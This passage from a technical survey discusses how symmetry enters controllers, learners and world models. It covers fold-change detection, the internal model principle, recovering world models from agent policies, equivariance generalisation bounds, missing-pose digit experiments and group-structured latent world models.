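
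#### Fold changes and the sniffer

The theorem's main application is fold-change detection, in which the response depends only on the ratio between the new input and the old one. A step from 2 to 4 then produces exactly the same output as a step from 5 to 10, whereas a step from 5 to 25 typically produces a different one. One circuit with this property is

ẋ = αu − δx, ẏ = βu/x − γy

where the Greek letters are positive constants. The variable x acts as a memory of the recent input level. Multiplying the input by p and the memory by p leaves u/x unchanged and multiplies ẋ by p, so the map that sends (x, y) to (px, y) is an equivariance.

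Rotations can work the same way. In another of their examples, the input and the memory are both vectors, and the output depends only on their inner product, so rotating both together doesn't change the output.

The "sniffer" circuit looks almost the same as the fold-change detector:

ẋ = αu − δx, ẏ = βu − γxy

The sniffer also returns to a fixed output under any constant input, but it has no symmetry of this kind. An equivariance would have to leave βu − γxy unchanged for every x and y. When y = 0, only the input term βu remains, so the transformation would have to leave the input unchanged. With all the constants set to 1, the output initially rises at a rate of 2 after the input steps from 2 to 4, but at a rate of 5 after a step from 5 to 10, even though both steps double the input.

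Even so, the sniffer is approximately invariant when y changes much faster than x. The output then quickly reaches (β/γ)(u/x), which depends only on the ratio u/x. Shoval and colleagues point out that scaling is a symmetry of the simplified system with this output. A biologist could therefore measure nearly perfect fold-change detection in a circuit whose full equations have no corresponding symmetry.

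#### From invariant outputs to tracking

One direction of the theorem is easy and doesn't require irreducibility. Given an equivariance, the chain rule shows that ρ maps solutions to solutions with the same output. The other direction follows the argument for the ring. The original system and one that transforms its input first behave identically from suitable starting states, so they are isomorphic by a theorem of Sussmann. That theorem supplies the hard part of the proof, which is that the map between the two systems is differentiable and covers the whole state space.

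Theorem 1 covers only outputs that stay the same when the input is transformed. When an agent tracks a moving hand, its readout should rotate with the hand, so the condition h(ρ(z)) = h(z) has to become h(ρ(z)) = g·h(z).

The uniqueness argument can be adapted to this case. As on the ring, the comparison system undoes g in its readout. This relabels the outputs reversibly, so distinguishable states stay distinguishable and the comparison system is still irreducible. If the relabelling is also analytic, Sussmann's theorem gives the required ρ.

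This version still assumes that the whole response transforms correctly, including the errors the system makes while it settles. On the ring, perfect accuracy guarantees this because every readout is right from the start. For a continuous tracker, it is an extra assumption, and the tanh agent violates it.

### Must a controller contain a model?

Control theorists have long claimed, more broadly, that anything that regulates a system must contain a model of it. An exact copy of a system would have all of its symmetries, so which symmetries a controller must have depends on what it copies and how exactly.

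Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Requiring simplicity excludes duplicate states, as minimality does on the ring. But critics have pointed out that the proof establishes less than the paper claimed, so it can't support a claim about symmetry.

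The internal model principle is better established. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version in the mid-1970s for linear systems. They showed that if a controller cancels a class of outside disturbances, and keeps doing so when the equations of the machinery it controls (the "plant") change, it must contain a subsystem that can generate those disturbances itself. To cancel any constant disturbance, it needs an integrator, which adds up the error over time and can hold any constant value. To cancel a sine wave of known frequency, it needs an oscillator.

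Successful regulation alone does not imply an internal model. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) notes that a system whose output is always zero, whatever its input, regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything. Sontag replaces the requirement that regulation survive changes to the plant with a requirement that sudden changes in the input show up in the output, along with some technical conditions that linear systems meet automatically. Under these conditions, the system must contain a subsystem that receives only the output and can generate every input signal in the class when that output is zero.

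This subsystem can be hard to see in a system's equations. In their review of the principle, Shoval and colleagues consider the system ẋ = −x + u, ẏ = −x − y + u, whose output y returns to zero under any constant input u. Neither equation looks like an integrator, but changing coordinates to z = x − y gives ż = y, so z integrates the output over time.

The principle has a narrow consequence for symmetry. The state of a sine-wave generator moves around a circle at constant speed, and rotating the circle is a symmetry of the generator's equations. An exact copy of the generator inside a controller has the same symmetry. But this symmetry comes from the signal source, which the copy needs to match only when the error is zero. Sontag's theorem doesn't require the rest of the system to respond symmetrically while it corrects an error.

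#### Doubts about the assumptions

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, break a more abstract version of the principle, due to Hepburn and Wonham, into four assumptions:

1. The environment runs on its own, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller sees only the plant.
2. The whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
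3. While the system is in its target states, the controller runs without using its input.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

They call the last assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. Without it, the theorem still yields a model, but the model covers the environment, plant and controller together instead of the environment alone. The third assumption excludes common designs. A controller that must counteract noise to stay within a margin of error has to keep reacting to the plant, so it never runs independently of it.

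"Model" has a weak meaning here as well. A controller models a system if a map from the system's states onto the controller's states is consistent with how both change over time. The map may merge several system states into one controller state, so a controller with a single unchanging state satisfies the definition trivially. When the map merges states, a symmetry of the system carries over to the controller only if merged states stay merged after the symmetry is applied. Baltieri and colleagues add that the map is part of an outside description of the system and need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

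#### Exact models are for exact regulation

*Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) explains why exact regulation is difficult. Regulating a continuous trajectory perfectly requires an internal generator that reproduces the trajectory perfectly. This is easy for constant signals because an integrator has no parameters to adjust, which helps explain why industrial controllers use integrators so widely. For more complicated signals, the internal model has to match the real parameters of the outside world, which is unrealistic in a variable environment.

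One example is a pendulum that has to follow a second pendulum with different damping and a different restoring force. The controller cancels these differences using the second pendulum's coefficients. If one coefficient is wrong, a leftover force keeps disturbing the motion, and the error generally doesn't settle to zero. A controller with slightly wrong coefficients still treats left and right alike, so it keeps the pendulum's mirror symmetry but doesn't track exactly.

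Sepulchre and colleagues suggest regulating only discrete events, such as the moments when the pendulum passes through its lowest point. Many different trajectories produce the same sequence of events, so this should require much less of the internal model. They acknowledge that no theory of event regulation exists yet.

Approximate regulation can work without an exact model. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini uses a simple household on/off thermostat to contrast the internal model principle with his own definition of a model. The thermostat has no integrator and never holds the temperature exactly constant, but it keeps it within a band, so the room stays comfortable.

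The thermostat still contains a model in Ruffini's sense, because its program shares information with the world. His theorem puts a number on this. If the world W and the regulator R share M bits, and switching the regulator on makes the output x simpler by Δ bits, then for some constant C

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

where P is the weight given to a particular pair of world and regulator after seeing the output. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the bound on that pair's weight.

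Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes low shared information exponentially unlikely. The bound doesn't establish this, because it applies to each pair separately. For example, if an off switch silences a machine that produces a million random bits, Δ is about a million, but M can't exceed the length of the switch's program, which might be a few bits. Each such machine gets a tiny weight, but there are about 2^1,000,000 of them, and the bound doesn't limit their combined weight.

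The nine-state tracker shares essentially as much information with the ring as the eight-state tracker does, so the amount of shared information can't reveal symmetry.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent pursues many goals, anyone who can query its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can recover a model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see every state and can reach any state from any other.

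A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n, so δ = 0.2 means it succeeds at least 80% as often.

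The recovery method uses either-or goals. If the robot heads for the engineer, its choice is evidence that the repair is less likely to succeed. A series of such choices can be used to estimate a probability. Suppose the agent will try one action n times from the same state and must commit in advance to one of two goals: a certain outcome will occur more than k times, or it will occur at most k times. As k increases, a competent agent eventually switches from the first goal to the second. The value of k at which it switches, divided by n, is an estimate of the outcome's probability.

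Write P for the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ for the recovered estimate. For n greater than 1, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent with n = 51. The same bound holds for an agent with n = 101 that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one. Competence at longer goals can therefore compensate for a high failure rate.

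The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or was trained. In *General agents need world models* (2025), the conference version of the paper, Richens, Everitt and Abel also tested the method on trained agents that were competent only on average and could fail some goals completely. The mean error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and shows that goals combining just two alternatives are enough.

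#### Where the guarantee is strong and where it fails

The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so transitions that always or never happen can be recovered exactly. This makes sense in a fully deterministic environment such as the ring. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so each attempt at a given goal either always succeeds or always fails. An agent whose failure rate is below 100% for each achievable goal must therefore succeed at all of them.

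For rare transitions, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. If an outcome has probability 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent with n = 51 is about 0.02. Agents with limited goals or imperfect performance may therefore never learn some rare events.

The guarantee does not hold for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. An agent needs a model in their sense only when it has to plan over several steps.

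#### What the theorem implies about symmetry

Richens and colleagues don't discuss symmetry, but their error bound limits how asymmetric the recovered model can be when the environment is symmetric. In a symmetric environment, a transition and its transformed copy have the same probability P. The recovered estimates for the two each lie within the error bound of P, so they differ by at most twice that bound. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent, the difference is at most 0.2. On the ring, the difference is zero, so the recovered model has all 16 symmetries.

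The model that an outsider recovers from the policy has this symmetry, but the policy itself may not. Suppose the ring agent's goal is to reach position 4 eventually. It can succeed by always stepping right or by always stepping left. A policy that always steps right for such goals breaks reflection symmetry, but it can still be optimal and yield a perfectly symmetric model.

The theorem also does not constrain the agent's internal states. An agent could keep count with the nine-state machine and choose its actions from the readout. It would make the same choices as an agent with eight states, so the recovery method would return the same symmetric ring for both.

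The theorem also assumes competence at goals throughout the environment, including goals that are transformed copies of one another. An agent that is competent only between positions 0 and 4 doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what the agent's policy implies for a step from position 6, even though that step is a rotated copy of one the agent knows well.

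## What learning theory says about learners with and without built-in symmetry

A model that predicts a symmetric environment accurately everywhere must make symmetric predictions, but a learner has usually seen only some of the situations it will meet. Learning theory describes how its errors on new examples depend on its built-in assumptions and the number of examples it has seen, and for symmetry some of the results are exact formulas.

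### What an asymmetric predictor pays

Averaging makes any predictor symmetric. To average a predictor f, apply every transformation g to the input, run f on each transformed copy, undo the transformation on each output, and take the mean:

f̄(x) = average over g of g⁻¹·f(g·x)

The remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, is the asymmetric part of f. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that the two parts contribute separately to the mean squared error:

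error of f = error of f̄ + average of |f⊥|²

The theorem assumes that the true rule is equivariant and that transforming a situation never changes how likely it is to occur. The proof is short when the true rule is invariant. The true rule and f̄ are then constant on each orbit, while f⊥ averages to zero there, so the cross term vanishes when we expand the square. Noise in the data adds the same amount to both sides.

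For example, suppose y = x₁ + x₂, which stays the same when the two inputs are swapped, and a learner fits the weights 1.3 and 0.7. Averaging over the swap gives weights of 1 and 1, which are correct here. The remainder is 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂. If the inputs are independent with unit variance, its average square is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the asymmetry adds 0.18 to the squared error.

The earlier 2ε bound limits how asymmetric an accurate model can be, and this result gives the error that its asymmetry adds. Anyone who knows the symmetry can average a trained model's outputs over transformed inputs, which reduces the error by the size of the remainder without retraining.

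Without the assumption about likelihood, though, the theorem's conclusion can fail. Suppose a model of the ring predicts how far a right step moves the agent. It correctly predicts 1 at positions 0 to 3, where it has training data, and wrongly predicts 0 at the other four. Averaging over the eight rotations gives a prediction of 0.5 everywhere. Over the whole ring, the mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, consistent with the theorem. But for an agent that steps right only from positions 0 to 3, the error rises from 0 to 0.25, because averaging mixes the model's correct predictions with its wrong ones.

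Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate how large the remainder will be in linear regression. Suppose there are d independent Gaussian inputs, n examples and noise of variance σ², and n is greater than d + 1. The remainder of an ordinary least-squares fit then costs on average

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A counts the independent ways in which the weights can be asymmetric. With 10 inputs, 31 examples and σ² = 1, the fit's whole error beyond the noise is 0.5. If the true rule is unaffected by any reordering of the inputs, all ten weights should be equal, so dim A is 9 and averaging removes 0.45 of that 0.5. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input changes nothing, dim A is 1 and averaging removes just 0.05.

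A similar formula holds for equivariant rules with several outputs. A linear map from eight numbers to eight numbers has 64 free weights, but one that respects the ring's rotations has 8, so dim A is 56. In all these cases, the extra error from not building in the symmetry shrinks as n grows, and a learner without it catches up given enough data from the whole space.

### How many examples a symmetry is worth

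Another way to measure the benefit is to count the examples it saves. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, do this for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases and penalises functions that vary too sharply. They compare a kernel that treats all members of an orbit as the same point with one that doesn't. For an invariant target, the invariant kernel's error shrinks in proportion to

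(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here s measures how smooth the target is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space that remains when each orbit counts as a single point.

A finite group divides the volume by the number of transformations, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that number. For example, if a function on a circle repeats every 45 degrees, one eighth of the circle determines the rest, so a learner with the symmetry built in does as well with 100 examples as a symmetry-blind learner does with 800. The exponent doesn't change, so the symmetry-blind learner's error falls at the same rate but stays higher by a constant factor.

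A continuous group can also reduce the dimension, and then the gap widens as data accumulate. For example, a function on the surface of a globe that depends only on latitude is unchanged when the globe rotates about its axis. The space of orbits is a line from pole to pole, so d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data without the symmetry built in, compared with about 18 times with it.

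Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no other method can beat these rates by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the full gain may require a lot of data. For finite groups on spheres, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) found a gain that approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows.

These theorems assume that the learner trains on examples from the whole space and is tested on the same distribution. They don't show whether an agent that has seen only part of an orbit can work out the missing part from other orbits.

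### A digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask whether a network trained on images of some classes in every pose can recognise another class in a pose not shown for that class in training. Similarly, a child handles toys from every angle but sees most furniture only the right way up, and can still recognise an overturned chair.

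The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image rotated in steps of 45 degrees to give eight poses. The training data contain every digit in all eight poses, except that one digit, say 5, has no upright images. After training, the network has to classify upright 5s. The experiment is repeated with each digit in turn as the incomplete class.

The three architectures were a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three did about as well on ordinary held-out images as on their training data, but were considerably less accurate on the missing pose.

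Training for longer did not improve accuracy on the missing pose. Some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after fitting their training data, which researchers call grokking. Perin and Deny looked for this by training for more than 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 in the main experiment.

As the number of rotation angles grew and the steps between poses became smaller, accuracy on the missing pose rose for all three architectures, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. This is weak evidence that they had learned about rotation, because with small steps the training data include 5s that are almost upright, so a network can succeed by matching the missing pose to a similar one it has seen.

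The task is harder for 6 and 9 because an upright 6 closely resembles an upside-down 9. Upside-down 9s are labelled 9 in the training data, so even a learner that handled rotation perfectly would struggle when 6 was the incomplete class. This resemblance can't explain failures on digits such as 5.

### Why the other digits don't help

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a known simplification. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, under the usual scaling of its initial weights, training it becomes equivalent to kernel regression. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and doesn't change during training.

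They first consider two images, say a 5 and a 3, each in N rotated poses. The 5s are labelled +1 and the 3s −1. The 2N images are arranged in a circle so that the labels alternate, and K is the table of similarities between them. If the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are, each row of K is a shifted copy of the row above, and K splits into separate frequencies, each with a strength λ. The correct, alternating labels form the fastest possible oscillation, which has strength λ_N.

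Now remove the label of one 5. Kernel regression fills the gap with the value that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible, where y is the list of all the labels. If the filled-in value is 1 − ε, this quantity equals

constant − 2ε/λ_N + ε²⟨1/λ⟩

where ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The minimum is at

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

The network classifies the missing image correctly if ε is less than 1.

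The smallest case has two poses of each digit. Suppose an image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to either image of the other digit, and 0.2 to the other pose of its own digit. The formula gives a prediction of about −1.5 for the missing 5, so the network misclassifies it as a 3. If the similarity between digits falls to 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.05, which is barely correct. If the similarity between the two poses of each digit also increases to 0.6, the prediction rises to 0.54.

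These changes affect the two quantities that control the error. Separating the classes raises λ_N, which shrinks the numerator. Packing the members of each orbit more densely increases the denominator. In the fully connected networks, Perin and Deny found that λ_N rose roughly in line with the distance between the two orbits' average images. The denominator rose roughly in line with the orbits' density, which they measured as one divided by the distance from a rotated image to its orbit's average.

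The formula explains why a complete set of 3s doesn't teach the network about 5s. The 3s enter the calculation only through their similarities to the other images. The formula doesn't represent the fact that the 3s are rotations of one another, or apply that fact to the 5s.

Real digits don't alternate this neatly, so Perin and Deny replaced the similarities at each separation with their average. They had no prior justification for this step, but the resulting formula closely tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits. A version for all ten classes, with 13 original images per class, also roughly matched the accuracy of a trained network of ordinary width. Both accuracies rose gradually with the number of angles, without a jump that would suggest the network had learned the symmetry.

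A convolutional network that averages each filter's responses over the whole image has the right symmetry built in, and it generalises perfectly to missing shifts. It assigns the same similarity to every pair of shifted copies of an image, so some frequencies have zero strength, the denominator becomes infinite, and ε is zero. A convolutional network that ends in an ordinary fully connected layer has no such guarantee, and it generalised poorly to missing shifts even though it applies the same filters at every location.

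One result fits the theory less well. The network with averaging isn't designed for rotations, but its errors on missing rotations were very low, though not zero. An architecture can therefore help with a symmetry it wasn't designed for. Perin and Deny speculate that the network picks up local details that rotated images share. When they used filters that didn't overlap, it failed on some pairs.

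### What the infinite-width assumption leaves open

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks "lack a mechanism to learn symmetries" that their designers haven't built in. Their evidence supports this for the networks and images they tested, but their theory assumes a kernel that never changes. A real network's kernel can change rapidly early in training, as the network learns features suited to its task. In principle, such a network could learn to treat rotated images as similar because doing so helped with the nine complete digits.

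Perin and Deny acknowledge that they can't rule this out for other datasets, deeper networks or other ways of setting the initial weights. Their experiments with ordinary networks make it less likely for small networks trained on rotated digits. The experiments don't show what happens in large networks with varied training data, or in world models, which receive sequences of observations and actions instead of labelled images. An agent that watches an object turn sees which images belong to the same orbit, information that a classifier never gets directly.

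The results also bear on the argument that compression would lead an agent to learn symmetry. A short description of the digits would store each image once, with a rule for rotating it. The networks evidently didn't find this description. Perin and Deny suggest that standard training favours smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs, and rotated copies of the same digit can be far apart in pixel space. They think a learner biased towards short programs might do better on this task, but say progress on building one has been limited.

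### Training on every transformed copy

Someone who knows the symmetry can fill the gaps in the data by adding every transformed copy of every example. This full augmentation raises orbit coverage to one for each example, which Perin and Deny deliberately avoid in their task. It makes the data symmetric, but the trained network may still not be.

The two-input example shows why. Suppose the only training example is that inputs of (1, 1) give 2. Swapping the inputs changes nothing, so the data are already fully augmented. Let the initial weights be 0.8 and 0.2. Gradient descent adjusts both weights by the same amount at each step, so it stops at 1.3 and 0.7. This model fits the data perfectly but predicts 1.3 for (1, 0) and 0.7 for (0, 1). The difference between the weights comes entirely from their random starting values, and further training on these data will not remove it.

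Many such models can be trained from different random starting weights. If the initialisation treats the two inputs alike, starting weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which lead to 0.7 and 1.3, are just as likely as 0.8 and 0.2, which lead to 1.3 and 0.7. The two trained weights are equal when averaged over all possible starts, so the average model is symmetric on every input, including those far from the training data.

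Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved a result of this kind for ensembles of infinitely wide networks trained with full augmentation. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that infinite width isn't necessary. Their proof covers many architectures, any compact group (including all finite groups and the rotations), and training on randomly chosen transformations instead of all of them at once.

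Both results concern the average over all possible networks, but a real ensemble has a limited number of members. In the two-input example, the average error from the leftover asymmetry is inversely proportional to the number of models, so if it is 0.18 for one model, it is 0.018 for an ensemble of ten. An agent that plans with a single network gets none of this reduction.

Weight-tying forces certain weights in a network to be equal, which guarantees invariance for every input. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev and colleagues (2023) studied single networks without tied weights that had learned invariance from data. They used maps of which pixels most affected the output, and concluded that the learned invariance was not the genuine invariance of networks with tied weights. As Perin and Deny describe the finding, a network trained on augmented data may not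 be equivariant outside its training distribution.

Moskalev and colleagues also tried penalising the invariance error directly during training. This brought the learned invariance significantly closer to genuine invariance, but partly by making the network less sensitive to any change in its input, so a low invariance error can be misleading.

In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), Nordenfors and Flinth show that regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective, can make the trained model itself equivariant when augmentation alone does not. In the two-input example, the data don't constrain the difference between the weights, so a penalty on large weights shrinks that difference to zero and makes the model equivariant.

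### What a false symmetry costs

All these benefits depend on the symmetry being real. Suppose that two equally likely situations in the same orbit need the outputs +1 and −1. An invariant model must give the same output c in both, so its mean squared error is

½(1 − c)² + ½(−1 − c)² = 1 + c²

In this case, a model forced to be invariant has an error of at least 1, however large it is and however much data it has, while a model without that constraint could reach zero.

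*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this calculation. An invariant model's best prediction on an orbit is the average of the correct outputs, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Its mean squared error is therefore at least the variance of the correct outputs within each orbit, averaged over the orbits and weighted by their probability. If the correct output is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, the best prediction is 0.8 and the minimum error is 0.36.

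The bound for equivariant models is derived the same way, after undoing the transformation on each output. On the ring with a wall between positions 5 and 6, a right step moves the agent by 1 from seven positions and by 0 from position 5. A model with rotation symmetry must predict the same movement everywhere. If all eight positions are equally likely, its best prediction is 7/8, which gives a mean squared error of 7/64, or about 0.11.

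For classification, an invariant model does best by giving each orbit its most common label, so its error rate is at least the total probability of the other labels. Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits, using a network forced to ignore quarter turns and reflections. Such a network shouldn't be able to tell a 6 from a 9, so in theory its accuracy is at most 90%. It reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6%. The whole difference came from the two ambiguous digits. The invariant network recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, compared with 95% and 96% for the ordinary network.

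A model's confidence matters too, especially if an agent uses it to plan. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) applies Wang and colleagues' categories to calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model with a wrongly imposed symmetry can still be well calibrated. For example, a classifier that can't distinguish 6 from 9 is well calibrated if it gives each a probability of one half, even though it is wrong half the time.

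### When a false symmetry still helps

Imposing a symmetry that is only slightly false can reduce a model's error. If the true rule has an asymmetric part, averaging the model replaces its estimate of that part with zero. This reduces the error whenever the estimate was less accurate than zero.

Suppose the true weights in the two-input example are 1.1 and 0.9, and the learner again fits 1.3 and 0.7. The fitted model has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Averaging the fitted weights gives 1 and 1, which reduces the error to 0.02 even though the true rule isn't symmetric.

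More data eventually reverses this. With two Gaussian inputs of unit variance and noise of variance 1, estimating the asymmetry from n examples adds an average error of 1/(n − 3), by the regression formula, while ignoring it always adds 0.02. The two errors are equal at n = 53, so the learner does better on average by assuming the false symmetry when it has fewer examples and by estimating both weights freely when it has more.

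### Symmetries that lead outside the data

The error bounds apply only when the data contain situations that contradict the symmetry. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic for a given situation and transformation when the transformed situation never occurs in the data, so the data neither confirm nor contradict the symmetry in that case. They had earlier found that imposing such a symmetry can improve performance on the original data, but in their 2023 paper they show that it can also do harm.

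Their simplest example has four points in three-dimensional space. One arrangement that works has (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) in one class and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) in the other. The sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. Suppose a linear classifier is required to ignore that sign. The data do not contradict this requirement, because flipping the sign of any point's third coordinate gives a point outside the data. But the classifier can then use only the first two coordinates, and no straight line in that plane separates the classes, so it can get at most three of the four points right.

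Imposed symmetry also made a useful clue harder to use in a simulated robot task. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey. A network that treated mirror images alike could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

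The extrinsic case matters most for an agent that needs to cope with new situations. The ring agent that has stayed on positions 0 to 4 faces it when predicting a step from position 6. Wang and colleagues assume that training and test situations come from the same distribution, so their theory can show whether imposing the symmetry makes positions 0 to 4 harder to learn, but not whether the prediction at position 6 will be right.

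## Experiments on prediction: symmetric and ordinary world models compared

Most of the learning theory assumes that training and test situations come from the same distribution. Experimenters can drop this assumption by training a world model on part of an orbit and testing it on the rest. They first need to give a model the symmetry, which is hard when the model's only input is images.

### How a symmetry gets into a learned model

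Much of this work starts from a definition by Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They call an agent's code for the states of the world a symmetry-based representation if it is equivariant to a group of transformations. It is also disentangled if it splits into parts that separate subgroups transform independently. For example, if an agent moves on a grid that wraps around in both directions, a disentangled code could have one angle for the column, which only sideways steps change, and another for the row, which only steps up or down change.

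Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) argue in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning Requires Interaction with Environments* that still images aren't enough to learn such a code. Suppose an agent has a photograph of each of eight rooms. In one building, the corridors lead through the rooms in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on to 7, then back to 0. In another building with identical rooms, they lead through 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 and back to 0. A circular code that suits one building puts the rooms in the wrong order for the other. Because the photographs are the same in both, the agent has to walk through the building to find out which code is right.

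The Homomorphism Autoencoder (Keurti and colleagues, 2023) learns the group from transitions like these, without being told what the group is. It encodes an observation, multiplies the code by a learned matrix for each action the agent takes, and decodes the result. Training compares the predicted codes and images with the real ones. Because the same matrices must work for whole sequences of actions, training favours matrices that combine the way the actions do, hence "homomorphism" in the name. On the ring of eight positions, the eighth power of the matrix for a right step should be the identity.

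These methods assume that the agent can undo its actions. If there is a wall between positions 5 and 6, a right step from 4 and a right step from 5 both end at 5, so no action can undo a right step in every case. Dean and colleagues extend equivariance and disentanglement to irreversible actions, and use their framework to compute the algebras of small worlds with features such as walls.

In 2022, Park and colleagues instead assumed that the designer knows the symmetry group but not how it changes the pixels. In their model, an unconstrained network converts each image into features, an equivariant encoder turns the features into a code, and an equivariant transition model predicts the next code. The equivariant parts can make full use of the features only if the features transform correctly, so training all the parts together encourages the unconstrained network to become approximately equivariant.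 The training objective pulls each predicted code towards the code of the true next state. It also pushes the predicted code away from the code of a random state, which prevents the model from collapsing to the same code for every state.

Park and colleagues tested the mixed design in five environments: flat and three-dimensional blocks on a grid, a version of the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, a robot arm with two joints, and a rotating teapot. In Rush Hour, actions such as "forward" are relative to the car, so rotating the scene leaves them unchanged. They reported that the mixed design could be more accurate and generalise better than either an unconstrained model or a fully equivariant one.

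### A code with the shape of the environment

A designer can also leave every network unconstrained and choose only the shape of the code. This is the approach of Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*. For an environment like the ring, the code is an angle, and the model predicts how much to add to it:

next code = code + Δ(code, action), wrapped around at a full turn

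On a ring of seven positions, the model learned to add one seventh of a turn for each step to the right, without being told how many positions there were.

This is a weaker assumption than rotation symmetry, because the design guarantees only that the code wraps around. Δ can depend on the current code, so the model could learn a different step size at each position, or even a wall.

The main tests measured how well a model predicted transitions hidden during training. The score is the percentage of hidden transitions for which the true next state was the closest match to the prediction. On a 5 by 5 grid that wraps around in both directions, with 10% of transitions hidden, the model with a code of two angles scored 96%, compared with 56% for a model with an ordinary code of the same size. In MiniGrid, where the agent turns or moves forward on a small grid, the symmetric model's code combined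 an angle for the agent's heading with two ordinary numbers for its position. It scored 86%, compared with 13% for the ordinary model.

The hardest environment was VizDoom, a first-person game in which the agent sees colour images and ten right turns make a full circle. With 20% of the transitions hidden, the model with an angle scored 81% and the ordinary model 59%. An earlier method that represents actions as rotation matrices scored 100% on the wrapping grid, better than the new model, but only 18% in VizDoom. Delliaux and colleagues take this as a sign that their design works better when only some features have the group structure.

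The gains are large, but the wrapping grid has only 25 positions, so few transitions were hidden, and the MiniGrid score varied a lot between runs. The designers also specified which parts of the code each action should leave unchanged, which may account for some of the gain in MiniGrid and VizDoom. More importantly, the hidden transitions came from the same distribution as the training data, so the models had to fill scattered gaps. This is easier than predicting a step from position 6 after seeing only positions 0 to 4.

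### Keeping track of objects out of view

An agent usually sees only part of its surroundings, and the unseen part keeps changing. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) use symmetries of motion to build a memory for this situation.

Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on the ring and can see only positions 7, 0 and 1. A ball at position 1 rolls one place to the right at each step, so it disappears at position 2 and comes back into view at position 7, six steps after it was at position 1. The model's memory is a map of the whole ring, centred on the agent, with a separate copy for each of several velocities. At each step, the model writes what it sees into every copy and then shifts each copy:

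shift = velocity of the copy − movement of the agent

In the copy for velocity +1, the trace of the ball moves one place per step, so it reaches position 7 at the same time as the ball. In the other copies, the trace drifts away from the ball. If the agent also steps right each time, the shift in the +1 copy is zero, which is correct because the ball stays at the same distance from the agent. To predict the next image, the model reads the part of the map that will be in view and takes the strongest signal across the copies.

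This memory has a symmetry called flow equivariance. Adding one place per step to every object's velocity would move each trace to the copy for the next velocity up, and the trace would otherwise develop as before.

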